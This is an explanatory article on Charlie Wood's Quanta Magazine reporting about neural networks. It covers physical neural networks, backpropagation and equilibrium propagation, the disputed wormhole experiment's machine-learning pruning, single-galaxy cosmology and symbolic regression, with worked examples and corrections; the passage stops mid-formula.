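# Charlie Wood's Quanta Magazine reporting on how neural networks work

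## Who is Charlie Wood, and how does he write about neural networks?

Charlie Wood is a senior staff writer at Quanta Magazine, an online magazine that covers mathematics, physics, biology and computer science for general readers. He covers physics. He writes about neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, mainly when physicists build them, use them as instruments or try to learn from them.

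A neural network is a system of adjustable numbers, usually arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Each number, called a weight, sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Training changes the weights step by step, using examples, to reduce the network's error. Nobody chooses the final weights by hand, so a network can give good answers without its builders knowing why. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned and how it reaches its outputs.

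Wood has a bachelor's degree in physics from Brown University, and he taught physics and English in Mozambique and Japan before he became a journalist. From November 2017 to October 2018 he wrote for Scienceline, a student magazine from New York University's science journalism programme, on subjects such as the Cassini spacecraft's fuel budget, shock therapy and Mongolian tree rings. He has also written for Popular Science, Scientific American and The Christian Science Monitor, according to his Live Science biography. His oldest article in Quanta Magazine's listing, from September 2018, is about quaternions, a nineteenth-century number system.

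### The articles

Quanta has published roughly a hundred articles by Wood. About seven of them turn on neural networks, or on machine learning more broadly, meaning programs that people tune on data instead of writing out every rule:

- 20 January 2022, *Any Single Galaxy Reveals the Composition of an Entire Universe*: a network infers how much matter a simulated universe contains from one of its galaxies.
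- 7 February 2022, *Quantum Complexity Tamed by Machine Learning*: AI systems help to predict how electrons behave in molecules.
- 10 May 2022, *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*: algorithms search for a short equation that fits a set of measurements.
- 31 May 2022, *How to Make the Universe Think for Us*: physicists build networks out of vibrations, voltages and lasers.
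- 23 March 2023, *Wormhole Experiment Called Into Question*: critics attack a quantum experiment that depended on machine learning.
- 23 April 2024, *AI Starts to Sift Through String Theory's Near-Endless Possibilities*: string theorists use machine learning to work out which particles a given shape of extra dimensions would produce.
- 9 January 2026, *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations*: specially trained networks turn up candidates for points where the mathematics of flow breaks down.

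Four of the seven articles came out in the first five months of 2022, and Wood has averaged less than one a year since then. His colleagues write most of Quanta's articles on language models (the networks behind chatbots) and on the theory of deep learning. Anil Ananthaswamy, for example, wrote *Self-Taught AI May Have a Lot in Common With the Human Brain*.

In June 2020, Wood wrote an earlier article on a related subject, the Ising model. This century-old model simplifies a magnet to a grid of arrows, each pointing up or down and influenced by its neighbours. Quanta Magazine's summary mentions uses from magnets to brains, but Wood does not explain neural networks in the article. The historical link between the two is spin glasses, disordered magnetic metals in which the pulls between arrows conflict. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used the mathematics of spin glasses to build simple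 networks that could learn and recall, as Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts. Such a network stores memories in the strengths of its connections. Given part of a memory, it fills in the gaps by moving to states of lower energy, as Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks physics roots* explains.

### How he builds an article

Wood likes to open with people in a room. Quanta Magazine's *How to Make the Universe Think for Us* begins at Cornell University, where "one of the world's worst neural networks" sits in a soundproofed crate and reads a handwritten 6 as a zero. Peter McMahon, who led its development, points out with a sheepish smile that the digit is sloppy. Logan Wright, a visiting researcher, admits to Wood that mistakes are common. The two then tip the crate over, revealing a vibrating plate instead of a computer chip. Wood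 candidly shows the device failing before he tells readers that it breaks new ground.

After setting the scene, Wood explains the mechanism in steps, usually with an everyday comparison for each. One example is Quanta Magazine's *Wormhole Experiment Called Into Question* (2023), which involves holography, the finding that certain quantum systems without gravity match, element for element, certain systems with gravity. Wood compares the mathematics to a pair of 3D glasses. With the glasses on, an object falls into one black hole and comes out of another. With the glasses off, a particle enters a cloud of other particles, dissolves into it and reassembles in a second cloud entangled with the first (entanglement is the quantum link that ties the states of separate particles together).

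The comparisons do pile up. There is an egg, a butterfly in a hurricane, a tornado boiled down to a handful of molecules and some draining bathwater, and a reader may lose track of which stands for what. The arithmetic works better. To simulate the clouds, a quantum computer needs a Hamiltonian, an equation that sets out how the particles influence one another. In the model that the experimenters wanted, particles interact in groups of four. The number of terms is therefore the number of ways to pick four particles out of *n*:

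*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) / 24

Wood leaves out the formula and gives the number of terms, which is 4,845 for 20 particles and 3,921,225 for 100. He reports that researchers would generally accept the wormhole behaviour as beyond dispute at 100 particles. Readers can see from these numbers, without a metaphor, why the experimenters had to simplify.

He also brings in physicists who belonged to neither side. John Preskill of Caltech told him that the evidence for a gravitational reading was weakening. Vincent Su of Berkeley and Hrant Gharibyan of Caltech had both worked on wormhole-like teleportation, so they knew the subject well but also had an interest in its future. Wood notes that the critics' analysis had not passed peer review and that both groups declined to comment. But he ends with Gharibyan's optimism about where the field is going, and his habit of ending on hope later drew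 a complaint.

### Funding and corrections

Quanta Magazine describes itself as "editorially independent". Its money comes from the Simons Foundation, a private charity that funds research in mathematics and basic science. The foundation also runs the Flatiron Institute in New York, whose astrophysicists took part in the single-galaxy study. When Quanta covers Flatiron work, it adds an editor's note disclosing the shared funder, leaving readers to judge how much the possible bias matters.

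The wormhole affair was a severe test of how Quanta handles corrections. On 30 November 2022, the magazine published a long report, with a film, under the headline "Physicists Create a Wormhole Using a Quantum Computer". Wood's colleague Natalie Wolchover wrote the report, as Peter Woit's *The Wormhole Publicity Stunt* (2022) makes clear. Woit is a mathematical physicist at Columbia University whom Wolchover quoted in the report.

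The experimenters, led by Maria Spiropulu of Caltech, had run a small simulation on Sycamore, Google's quantum computer. It was based on the SYK model, in which particles interact in groups of four with random strengths. When the number of particles is very large, physicists can translate this model into a simple theory of gravity. The team linked two copies of a much reduced version, put a qubit (a unit of quantum information) into one and detected it in the other. In the gravitational description, the qubit had crossed a wormhole.

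Physicists objected at once, mainly to the headline and the excitement. Scott Aaronson, in *Google's Sycamore chip* (2022), pointed out that nine qubits take only 512 numbers to describe, which any laptop can handle, and that people who simulate a black hole on an ordinary computer do not announce that they have created one. He thought the New York Times had done a much better job than Quanta. He also made clear that journalists had not invented the idea, since some prominent theorists do speak of the simulated wormhole as a real one. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons, in *Simulated Wormholes for My Real Friends, Real Wormholes for My Simulated Friends* (2022), found no technical error in Wolchover's text but thought the headline did the damage, because many more people see a headline than read the article. The press office at Caltech, Spiropulu's own university, had been more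 careful and told readers in *Physicists observe wormhole dynamics using a quantum computer* that the experiment had not created an actual wormhole.

Quanta's editors first made small changes, adding "Holographic" to the headline and replacing a tweet about physicists who "have built a wormhole" with one about a "mathematical analog". According to Woit's *Publicity Stunt Fallout* (2022), Thomas Lin, then the chief editor, saw no reason to go further because quantum gravity experts had not complained to him. A technical challenge in February 2023 led the editors to do more. *Physicists Create a Holographic Wormhole Using a Quantum Computer* (2022) now opens with a note in which they give the critics' conclusion and report that independent experts find it compelling. Under the film, they wrote more bluntly that an independent team had presented evidence that the research "did not create any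 wormholes, holographic or otherwise".

### What machine learning had to do with the wormhole

Wood reported the challenge in March 2023. That article is the more useful of the two Quanta articles for a reader interested in neural networks, because the argument depends on how the team had simplified the model.

They started from an SYK model with 10 particles and 210 terms, far too many for Sycamore. Alex Zlokapa, a student on the team, treated the interactions between particles as the connections of a neural network. He then trained the network to keep its teleportation signal while dropping as many connections as possible. Five terms remained, involving seven of the ten particles. *Quantum chaos in the sparse SYK model* (2024), which Preskill co-wrote, gives the same count. Wood describes the starting model correctly, but Wolchover had described it as a seven-particle model with hundreds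 of interactions, which cannot be right because seven particles form only 35 groups of four.

The team had trained the five-term model to show one property of a wormhole, and it apparently showed a second that they hadn't trained it for. As information about one particle spreads over groups of others, each contribution carries a phase, which is like the angle of a clock hand. In the model, this angle changed in proportion to the size of the group. Theorists call this size winding, and they had derived its "perfect" form as a likely sign of gravity.

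Kobrin, Schuster and Yao (2023) challenged the result in *Comment on "Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor"*. All five terms in the model commute, which means roughly that the order in which they act makes no difference, and such a system cannot scramble information chaotically as a black hole should. A disturbance should die away for good, but in the five-term model it kept coming back. The original team missed this because they averaged over the particles, and the average decays even though the individual curves rise and fall. Kobrin and colleagues also found similar size winding when they gave the five terms random strengths and when they chose random commuting terms. In the larger commuting systems they examined, the perfect pattern did not persist.

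Their remaining objection is about the training. Zlokapa's procedure scored the model on teleportation with one pair of particles, and the team reported the signal for that same pair. When Kobrin and colleagues tested the other pairs, the five-term model gave large oscillations that differed from pair to pair, whereas every pair in the 10-particle SYK model gives the same single peak over time. This problem is familiar from neural networks. Training preserves what the score measures, so good results on the training cases are weak evidence about anything else.

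Wood leaves this objection out. He explains the commuting terms and the random models clearly, and he quotes Gharibyan and Preskill praising the pruning idea. But he describes the algorithm as meant to prune "only the connections that don't affect the cloud's ability to teleport", and he doesn't mention that the score covered just two particles. The omission matters because the objection contains a lesson about machine learning that general readers could apply outside this dispute about quantum gravity.

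The original team answered later that month, too late for Wood's article. In *Comment on "Comment on 'Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor'"*, Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues (2023) argued that the relevant moment is teleportation, at time 2.8 in the model's units, and that the disturbances return only by about time 10. They found that the untrained particles wind too, though the slowest do so at around time 4, as lighter particles would if they took longer to cross a wormhole. The teleportation signal remained when they added a sixth term that does not commute with the rest. Of 1,000 random models of the same form that they tested at time 2.8, 29% matched the trained model's winding on their best two particles, and 3% matched it on all of them.

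These numbers give the team only limited support. The 3% does show that Kobrin and colleagues overstated how ordinary the model is. But if nearly a third of random models do as well on two particles, then the good two-particle winding that training produced is weak evidence of gravity. Jafferis and colleagues partly concede this when they write that some explanation without gravity always exists, and that their learning procedure had smoothed away details of what happens after the teleportation. The two sides disagree less about the calculations than about how much of gravity's behaviour a model must share before it is fair to use the word "wormhole". Nature published the criticism and a reply in 2025, and *Quantum simulation of traversable-wormhole-inspired quantum teleportation* (2026) cites both.

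Gharibyan suggested to Wood that the problem might be fixed by training again and rewarding the algorithm for chaotic models whose terms do not commute. That may be hard, judging by a model in the team's own supplementary material. It was trained with a different score, which favoured a strong contrast between the conditions that open the wormhole and those that close it. According to Kobrin and colleagues, that model does not fully commute and settles down more as it should, but it lacks perfect size winding. None of the team's models had both properties.

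Woit disliked Wood's article almost as much as Wolchover's. He called it "just about as hype-laden" in *Not Quite What Happened* (2023), and objected that Wood quoted no expert on the details in dispute, cited "five independent experts" without naming them and repeated the promise of quantum gravity in the lab. The complaint about the experts is fair, because although Preskill's doubts are on the record, a reader cannot tell who the five were or what each of them found wrong. The charge of hype is harder to sustain, since Wood tells readers in the third paragraph that the result "wasn't really a holographic wormhole in any meaningful sense". Woit thought Wood's report from the same month on a disputed room-temperature superconductor was much more even-handed, and suggested this was because other laboratories can try to repeat an experiment but cannot check a theorist's interpretation that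 way.

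## How does he explain the way a network computes and learns?

Wood's fullest explanation of a neural network comes in *How to Make the Universe Think for Us*, the May 2022 article that opens with the misread 6. The article is about physical neural networks, which are material systems, such as a vibrating plate or a circuit, that researchers train to do a network's calculation through their own physical behaviour. Before describing these systems, Wood explains an ordinary digital network in four short paragraphs.

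### Reading a digit

Wood calls the network's units neurons. When the network reads a handwritten 4, its first layer stores the shade of each pixel. The network then works forward one layer at a time, multiplying each layer's values by the weights to fill the next. The neuron with the highest value in the last layer gives the answer, so if the second neuron has the highest value, the answer is 2.

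This is right as far as it goes, but it leaves out two operations. Each unit receives a number from every unit in the layer before, and the network adds these numbers up. It then passes the sum through a nonlinear function, *f*. A common choice keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For a network with one layer between input and output, the whole calculation is:

*h* = *f*(*Wx*)

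*y* = *Vh*

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *W* is the table (or matrix) of weights leading to the middle layer, *h* is the list of values in that layer, *V* is the second table of weights, and *y* is the list of scores for the ten digits.

Wood never mentions *f*, and a reader who followed his description would build a much weaker network. Without *f*, the two lines become *y* = *V*(*Wx*) = (*VW*)*x*. The two tables multiply into a single table, so the second layer and any layers after it add nothing.

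A single table cannot do some very simple jobs, such as XOR, which means answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. In a linear network, if switching on either input raises the output from 0 to 1, switching on both raises it to 2. The function *f*(*z*) = max(0, *z*) makes the problem easy, because *f*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *f*(*x*₂ − *x*₁) gives the right answer in all four cases.

### Correcting the weights

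Training, in Wood's account, works backward. An algorithm compares the scores with the right answer, then steps back through the layers and calculates how to change each weight. He names the procedure, backpropagation, but doesn't work through an example. The smallest useful one has a single input, a single middle unit and a single output, with *f* = max(0, *z*):

- **Forward.** With input *x* = 1 and weights *w* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the middle unit has the value 0.5 and the output is 1. If the target is 0, the loss (half the squared error) is 0.5.
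- **Backward.** The loss changes with the output at a rate of 1, the output changes with the middle unit at a rate of *v* = 2, and the middle unit changes with *w* at a rate of *x* = 1. Multiplying these rates gives the gradient for *w*, which is 2.
- **Update.** A step of 0.1 times the gradient moves *w* from 0.5 to 0.3. The output falls to 0.6 and the loss to 0.18.

A real training step would change *v* too. The gradient for *v* starts with the same rate of 1 at the output, which the algorithm has already worked out. Going backward lets the algorithm reuse such results, so one pass gives the gradient for every weight. An alternative is to change each weight slightly and rerun the network to see the effect, but that takes one run per weight, and GPT-3, the language model Wood uses as an example, has 175 billion weights.

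### The plate, the circuit and the crystal

According to Wood, Peter McMahon wondered whether an object that moves smoothly could carry out a neural network's calculation. The idea came from research on why deeper networks recognise images better. In one common design, each layer makes a small change to the values it receives, much as a simulation moves a planet along in small steps of time. With more layers and smaller changes, the calculation approaches smooth motion.

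Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, tried three such objects on a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Device | How the image and weights enter | Accuracy | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium plate | As sound, in three passes | 87% | Rescales the signal before each pass; without the plate, accuracy is 10%, the same as guessing |
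| Transistor circuit | As a varying voltage, in three passes | 93% | Rescales the signal and averages the answers of seven networks |
| Laser and crystal | As the colours of a light pulse, in two passes | 97% | Runs trained layers on the image first; the digital baseline is about 90% |

Wood reports the three accuracies correctly but leaves out how much of the work a digital computer did. This matters most for the 97%, which came from a hybrid system whose digital layers contain about 49,000 trained numbers and process the image before any light reaches the crystal. The crystal cut the errors from roughly ten in a hundred to three. That is a real gain, and Wright and colleagues estimate that it would usually take about ten times as many digital operations. They also gave the crystal a task with very little digital help, recognising spoken vowels from 12 measurements, and it reached 93% after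 five passes. But they acknowledge that a linear model can solve that task almost perfectly.

The plate does most of the computation itself, but that computation is simple. A linear model predicted the plate's response to within about 1%, so by the argument about *VW*, three passes through it amount to one linear step. This explains why the plate's 87% is close to what a digital linear classifier achieves. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, attributed the circuit's lead over the plate to the circuit's nonlinearity. Wood never told his readers about *f*, so they can't see this.

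He also makes a mistake about the plate, writing that it received two sounds, one for the image and one for the weights, and merged them. In the experiment, a computer combined the image and weights beforehand by multiplying each pixel by one trained number and adding another. A linear plate couldn't have done this itself, because weights sent as a separate sound would have added the same thing to the output whatever the image was. The crystal, however, multiplies pairs of incoming frequencies, so in the vowel test the weights could travel in one part of a pulse's spectrum and the data in another (Wood describes two beams).

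Training is harder, because backpropagation requires the rate at which the output changes with each weight, and a real metal plate has no formula to differentiate. Wood explains that the team made a digital model of each device and ran the model backward. He doesn't mention that the forward pass always used the real device, which is the central idea of the method, physics-aware training. The computer compares the device's actual output with the target and uses the model only to estimate which way to move the weights.

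Wright and colleagues also tried training entirely in simulation and then transferring the weights to the crystal. Accuracy on the vowels never exceeded about 40%, even though the model was typically only 1–2% off. Small errors grow as each layer passes them to the next. In the team's toy example, a model off by 0.5% after one layer is off by 3% after five and by 30% after twenty.

### Learning without running backward

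Some physicists want the material to learn by itself. Wood describes Florian Marquardt's proposal for an optical system that literally runs in reverse, and a method called equilibrium propagation that works without running in reverse.

Wood asks readers to picture a grid of arrows joined by springs. You twist the arrows on one side to match the image and wait for the rest to settle, and the arrows on the far side give the answer. Then you attach more arrows that show the correct answer, let the grid settle again, and tighten or loosen each spring according to how the arrows at its ends have changed. This is the best comparison in the article because each of its steps corresponds to a step in the algorithm.

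Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, used a network of the kind Hopfield had introduced, which settles into a state of low energy. They hold the inputs fixed and let everything else settle, and the outputs of this "free" state are the network's answer. Then they add a term β*C* to the energy, where *C* is the loss and β is a small positive number. The new term pulls the outputs slightly toward the target, the pull spreads back through the connections, and the network settles into a "nudged" state nearby. If *s* is the value a unit passes on in the free state and *s*′ its value in the nudged state, the weight between units *i* and *j* changes in proportion to:

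(*s*′ᵢ*s*′ⱼ − *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ) / β

Each connection needs to know only what is happening at its own two ends, which makes the rule attractive for hardware.

The method is equivalent to backpropagation only in the limit where β, the nudge's strength, shrinks to zero, though Wood tells readers that the two are equivalent. In a network with one input of 1, joined by a weight of 0.5 to one output *u*, with a target of 0 and no nonlinear function, the energy is *u*²/2 − 0.5*u*, which is lowest at *u* = 0.5. Adding the nudge moves the lowest point to 0.5/(1 + β), and the rule then gives a change proportional to −0.5/(1 + β). Backpropagation gives −0.5, while the rule gives −0.25 with β = 1, −0.45 with β = 0.1, and −0.495 with β = 0.01. Wood's arrows can't show this difference because they have only two states, while Scellier and Bengio's units vary continuously.

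He also calls the method "unidirectional". The network never has to run in reverse, but every connection must act equally strongly in both directions, as a spring does. Scellier and Bengio describe this requirement as perhaps the main difficulty with the idea that brains learn this way. Wood doesn't mention the requirement, although he has just quoted Scellier saying that communication between neurons is "only one-way".

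In simulation, the method misread 2–3% of handwritten digits. Wood reports that Julie Grollier and Jérémie Laydevant ran it on a D-Wave quantum annealer, a machine with thousands of interacting superconductors, but that the machine could not update its own weights.

### A circuit that changes its own weights

*Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning* (Dillavou, Stern and colleagues, 2021) describes a circuit at the University of Pennsylvania that learns. It consists of two identical networks of 16 variable resistors, which act as the weights. Both networks receive the same input voltages. The first settles freely, while the team holds the second's outputs a little closer to the right answer. With two copies, the circuit doesn't have to store one state while it settles into the other.

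In each network, the current settles into the pattern that wastes the least power. Under the rule, called coupled learning, each resistance *R* changes in proportion to:

(*V*c² − *V*f²) / *R*²

where *V*c and *V*f are the voltage drops across that resistor in the nudged and free networks. Where the nudged network has the larger drop, the resistance goes up. This makes the nudged pattern cheaper in power compared with the free one, so next time the free network settles closer to the right answer. The circuit used a cruder version of the rule, in which each resistor moved one step up or down depending on which drop was larger.

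Wood writes that the second circuit "starts with the correct answer", but in the flower test he describes, the team moved its outputs only a tenth of the way toward that answer. They trained the circuit on four measurements from each of 30 irises and tested it on another 120. It named the species correctly more than 95% of the time. Wood gives this figure but does not mention that, in the same paper, logistic regression, a standard linear method, gets 98%. More distinctively, the circuit could relearn a task after the team had cut nearly a third of its connections.

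The circuit was also linear, so it could not learn XOR. Wood doesn't mention this, though he does report that the group was working on a more capable device. Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, called linearity a "fatal flaw" and replaced the resistors with transistors. The new circuit had 32 connections and learned XOR in about five seconds. Its nudges went halfway to the target for XOR and all the way for fitting curves. The theory assumes very small nudges, but in real electronics these produce a signal too weak to be practical.

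### Can any physical system be a neural network?

McMahon told Wood that "any physical system can be a neural network", and Wood writes that in principle any system with "Byzantine behavior" can serve as one. Wright and colleagues were more careful. They wrote of "virtually any controllable physical system" and warned that some systems may suit only a narrow class of calculations.

Complicated behaviour isn't enough. The plate has many patterns of vibration, but it responds almost linearly, so it could not learn XOR unless the computer supplied the nonlinearity when encoding the input or reading the output. *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that many physical learning networks have no activation function (the *f* above) and therefore reduce to linear ones.

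*Universality of physical neural networks with multivariate nonlinearity* (2025) gives a theorem showing that, for some physical neural networks, the ability to approximate any function depends on the mathematical form of the material's response. In an ordinary layer, the weights mix the inputs, and then a nonlinear function *f* acts on each result separately. In the physical layers that the theorem covers, people can adjust only the individual inputs, so the material has to provide both the mixing and the nonlinearity.

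A weaker form of McMahon's claim does hold up. *Power law scaling for classification accuracy in physical neural networks* (2026) reports that results from physically different systems fall on a single curve, which depends on the task and not on the material. Accuracy depends on how well a system's states separate the categories, which researchers can measure before any training. Many materials may therefore work, provided they are controllable and nonlinear enough for the task.

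### GPT-3 on a child's diet

Wood motivates the effort by comparing energy use. A child learns to talk, read and play on less than 2,000 calories a day, he writes, whereas on the same diet GPT-3 "would have taken a millennium to learn to chat". He gives no source or calculation, but the claim is easy to check. 2,000 food calories (kilocalories) a day is 2.32 kilowatt-hours, or about 850 kilowatt-hours a year.

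Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put GPT-3's training at 1,287 megawatt-hours, about the energy in 1,500 years of food for one person. *Energy Concerns with HPC Systems and Applications* (2023) cites an estimate of 936 megawatt-hours, or 1,100 years. Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020), in *Carbontracker*, estimated only 189 megawatt-hours, or about 220 years, but they assumed that the chips always ran at their top rated speed, which they don't in practice. Patterson and colleagues used measured power, so their figure deserves more weight. "A millennium" is a fair round number.

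The gap has since grown much wider. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours, or the energy in about 365,000 years of the same diet. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI and covers only the final training run. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models.

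Wood's use of the comparison is flawed, however, because it concerns the energy used in training, and the Cornell devices, to which he gives the most space, don't save any of that. Wright and colleagues state that physics-aware training brings significant benefits only after training is over, because the training itself needs the digital model. Savings at that stage could still be valuable, since running trained networks accounts for up to 90% of the energy used in commercial deep learning, by the estimate they cite. But of the machines in the article, only those that learn by themselves, like the one in Pennsylvania, could reduce the training energy in Wood's comparison.

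### Physical networks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now work with a wide range of materials. The review *Beyond Silicon* (2026) covers magnetic, superconducting, optical, mechanical and microfluidic systems. Training is still the bottleneck. *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) criticises physics-aware training for still depending on digital models, and proposes giving each physical unit its own training goal. Equilibrium propagation has a different problem because the hardware must compare two states, which has required either extra memory or a duplicate circuit. *Two-State Dynamical Synapses as a Physical Substrate for Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) proposes connections that store the earlier state themselves.

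McMahon's own group concedes that most physical networks have been substantially less accurate than digital ones. In *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks* (2026), King, Saebo and colleagues, including Laydevant, attribute much of the gap to outdated training methods. In one of their designs, the units are oscillators that pull one another into step, and the strengths of the pulls are the weights. With modern training methods, their best network read 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder test with small colour photographs, accuracy rose from 64% to 86.4% when they arranged one type of system in a more modern layout, and to 92.2% with additional training techniques.

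All of these results come from simulations. King and colleagues project that a network of 400 oscillators would use between ten and ten thousand times less energy per digit than digital hardware of similar accuracy, but nobody has measured this on a device.

Self-learning circuits have also grown, though again in simulation. In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated transistor networks that use coupled learning. One network with 1,247 connections correctly identified 353 of 360 small digit images (98.06%), compared with roughly 96% for linear classifiers. Accuracy fell to 96.9% when the simulation included realistic noise and mismatched transistors.

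Their largest network, with 13,664 connections, can produce limited language. It takes up to seven words or word pieces and selects the next from a vocabulary of 122. After training on 5,762 sentences about quantum mechanics, it can write grammatical sentences that were not in its training set, but it relies on a conventional language model to turn words into voltages. According to Pandey and colleagues, the largest nonlinear circuit of this type that anyone had physically built had 32 connections.

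## What has he reported about finding out what a network has learned?

Wood wrote two articles for Quanta Magazine in 2022 about getting explanations from machine learning. In January, *Any Single Galaxy Reveals the Composition of an Entire Universe* followed astrophysicists who could not fully explain why their network worked so well. In May, *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* covered programs that give their results as short equations. Researchers had extracted some of these equations from trained networks.

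### One galaxy from each universe

The research in the January story began as a student exercise. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro of the Flatiron Institute, which shares a funder with Quanta, asked Jupiter Ding, a Princeton undergraduate, to build a network that estimates properties of a simulated universe from one of its galaxies. The network estimated the density of matter so well that Villaescusa-Navarro suspected a mistake.

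The galaxies came from CAMELS, a collection of 2,000 simulated universes in which matter makes up between 10% and 50% of each universe and dark energy the rest. For each galaxy, the network received up to 17 numbers, such as the mass of its stars, its size and its maximum rotation speed. Wood writes that the network studied nearly a million galaxies and predicted the density to within 10%. In *Cosmology with one galaxy?* (2022), however, Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues trained separate networks on two sets of 1,000 universes, using 850 from each set for training and keeping 50 for the final test.

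The 10% is the average size of the error bars the network puts on its own predictions. Its actual errors were typically about 0.034, on a scale where 0.3 means 30% matter. Always guessing 0.3 would give a typical error of about 0.115, so the network had clearly learned something.

### Hiding one property at a time

To find out what the network had learned, Wood says, the team hid one of the 17 properties from it, retrained it and recorded the error, then restored that property and hid another. After trying all 17, they permanently dropped the one whose absence raised the error least and started again with 16. Getting down to a single property takes about 150 rounds of training.

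That would have taken too much computing with neural networks, so Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, a faster method that combines many small decision trees. Wood's account is therefore slightly wrong, because the ranking describes a different kind of model trained on the same task. The ranking does seem to carry over to neural networks, since the error of one trained on only the five highest-ranked properties rose by a modest 27%.

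The team had also tried standard tools that score how much each input influences a trained network, but these didn't work well, probably because many galaxy properties rise and fall together. A network trained on the five properties that one such tool, SHAP, ranked highest had a 47% larger error. Hiding properties has a related weakness, because when two properties carry the same information, removing either one raises the error only slightly. The team warned that removing two at a time might produce a different ranking.

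Rotation speed ranked near the top. Wood explains that galaxies in a universe with more dark matter should be heavier and spin faster, but that this relationship alone is too rough to be much use. A model given only rotation speed had an error of about 0.1, hardly better than guessing. Even a network also given the mass of the stars and the simulation's exact settings for supernovae and black holes had an error 91% larger than one given all the properties. The information is spread over several properties, which the experiments identify without revealing how the network combines them.

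Wood does not mention that every universe in the study contained the same density of ordinary matter. The network could therefore have been measuring the ratio of ordinary matter to all matter. In six extra simulations that varied both densities, rotation speed followed this ratio more closely than the total density. Wood also writes that the team "checked to make sure" that the network was not exploiting the simulation's code. The team thought this unlikely, but wrote that they could not completely rule out a numerical artefact.

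### The other recipe

The two sets of universes, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, use different approximations for processes such as exploding stars and black-hole jets. Networks trained on one set made bad predictions for the other. Wood calls this a major weakness and notes that the Milky Way follows neither set of approximations. He concludes that the network finds solutions specific to each set. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues left open a second explanation, that the two sets may contain such different galaxies that the network is extrapolating beyond its training data.

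There is some evidence for the second explanation. In *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, Echeverri, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2023) tested networks on four recipes. None worked reliably on all four, but a minority of galaxies accounted for much of the error. A network trained on a recipe called Astrid made predictions more than about 2.6 error bars from the truth for 11% of IllustrisTNG galaxies and 26% of SIMBA galaxies. These galaxies tended to have properties that are unusual in Astrid. Leaving them out greatly improved the results, but the team could identify them only because they already knew the right answers. Training on two recipes together did not improve results on a third.

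Using more galaxies doesn't solve the problem either. *Cosmology with multiple galaxies* (2023) reports that the method becomes more precise within a recipe but still fails on others. Contardo, Trotta and colleagues (2025), in *On the effects of parameters on galaxy properties in CAMELS*, found that changing the density of matter strongly shifts galaxy properties, which explains why a network can detect it. But two recipes with identical settings still produce different populations of galaxies. They cite an analysis that compared real galaxies with the simulations and got a matter density of 0.27 with IllustrisTNG, 0.44 with Astrid and 0.14 with SIMBA, compared with an accepted value of about 0.3. Wood was right to tell readers in 2022 that the method was far from ready for real observations.

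### Equations that mutate

The programs in Wood's May article use symbolic regression, an automated search for a short equation that fits a set of data. A typical program starts with random equations and changes them, for example by turning *m*₁*m*₂/*r* into *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² or swapping part of one equation for part of another. It keeps the versions that fit best and repeats this over many generations.

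Longer equations can always fit the data more closely, so the program also needs a penalty for length. Two researchers at a Spanish university, Rovira i Virgili, disliked leaving this penalty to the programmer's taste: Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo. They had also seen Eureqa, a well-known program from 2009, return a completely different formula after a slight change in the data.

Their "Bayesian machine scientist" starts from equations collected from Wikipedia. Operations common there, such as addition, make a candidate equation more probable before the program processes any data. The program then selects the equation that compresses the data most. Wood's example is 1,000 dots on a straight line, which you can replace with two numbers, the line's slope and height.

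This is a good picture, but it assumes that the dots lie exactly on the line and that you already know their horizontal positions. Real measurements scatter, so a full description has to include the scatter. The total length to minimise is:

*L* = −ln *p*(*D*|*m*) − ln *p*(*m*)

Here *p*(*m*) is the equation's starting probability and *p*(*D*|*m*) is the probability of the data if the equation is true. The first term is the length needed to describe the data once you have the equation, and the second is the length needed to write down the equation. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) uses an approximation in which each adjustable constant adds ½ ln *N* to the length for *N* data points. To offset that added length, a curve with one more constant than the line must reduce the mean squared error by about 0.7% with 1,000 dots, or about 21% with ten. Any extra symbols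 raise the required reduction further.

Guimerà told Wood that "there is no arbitrariness here". In the 2025 paper, he and Sales-Pardo concede that the choice of starting probabilities is arbitrary "in a sense", though they make it openly and it matters less as data accumulate. They also ran a test much like Wood's example, with up to 1,000 noisy points scattered around a line. Both their program and PySR, a popular open-source alternative, found the line when there was little noise. With a lot of noise, PySR produced needlessly complicated curves, while their program sometimes chose a formula simpler than the true one. The comparison is limited because PySR ran on its default settings.

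### When the true equation is out of reach

Wood ends with a limit that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's group discovered. Above a certain level of noise, their program could never recover the equation that generated the data. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, explain this by compression. As noise grows, the true equation compresses the data less, until a trivial one such as "*y* is constant" gives a shorter total description.

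A reader could easily take the threshold for a fixed barrier, but it rises with the amount of data. For large data sets, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues estimate an upper bound on it as:

*s* ≈ √[*vN* / (2Δ + (*k* − 1) ln *N*)]

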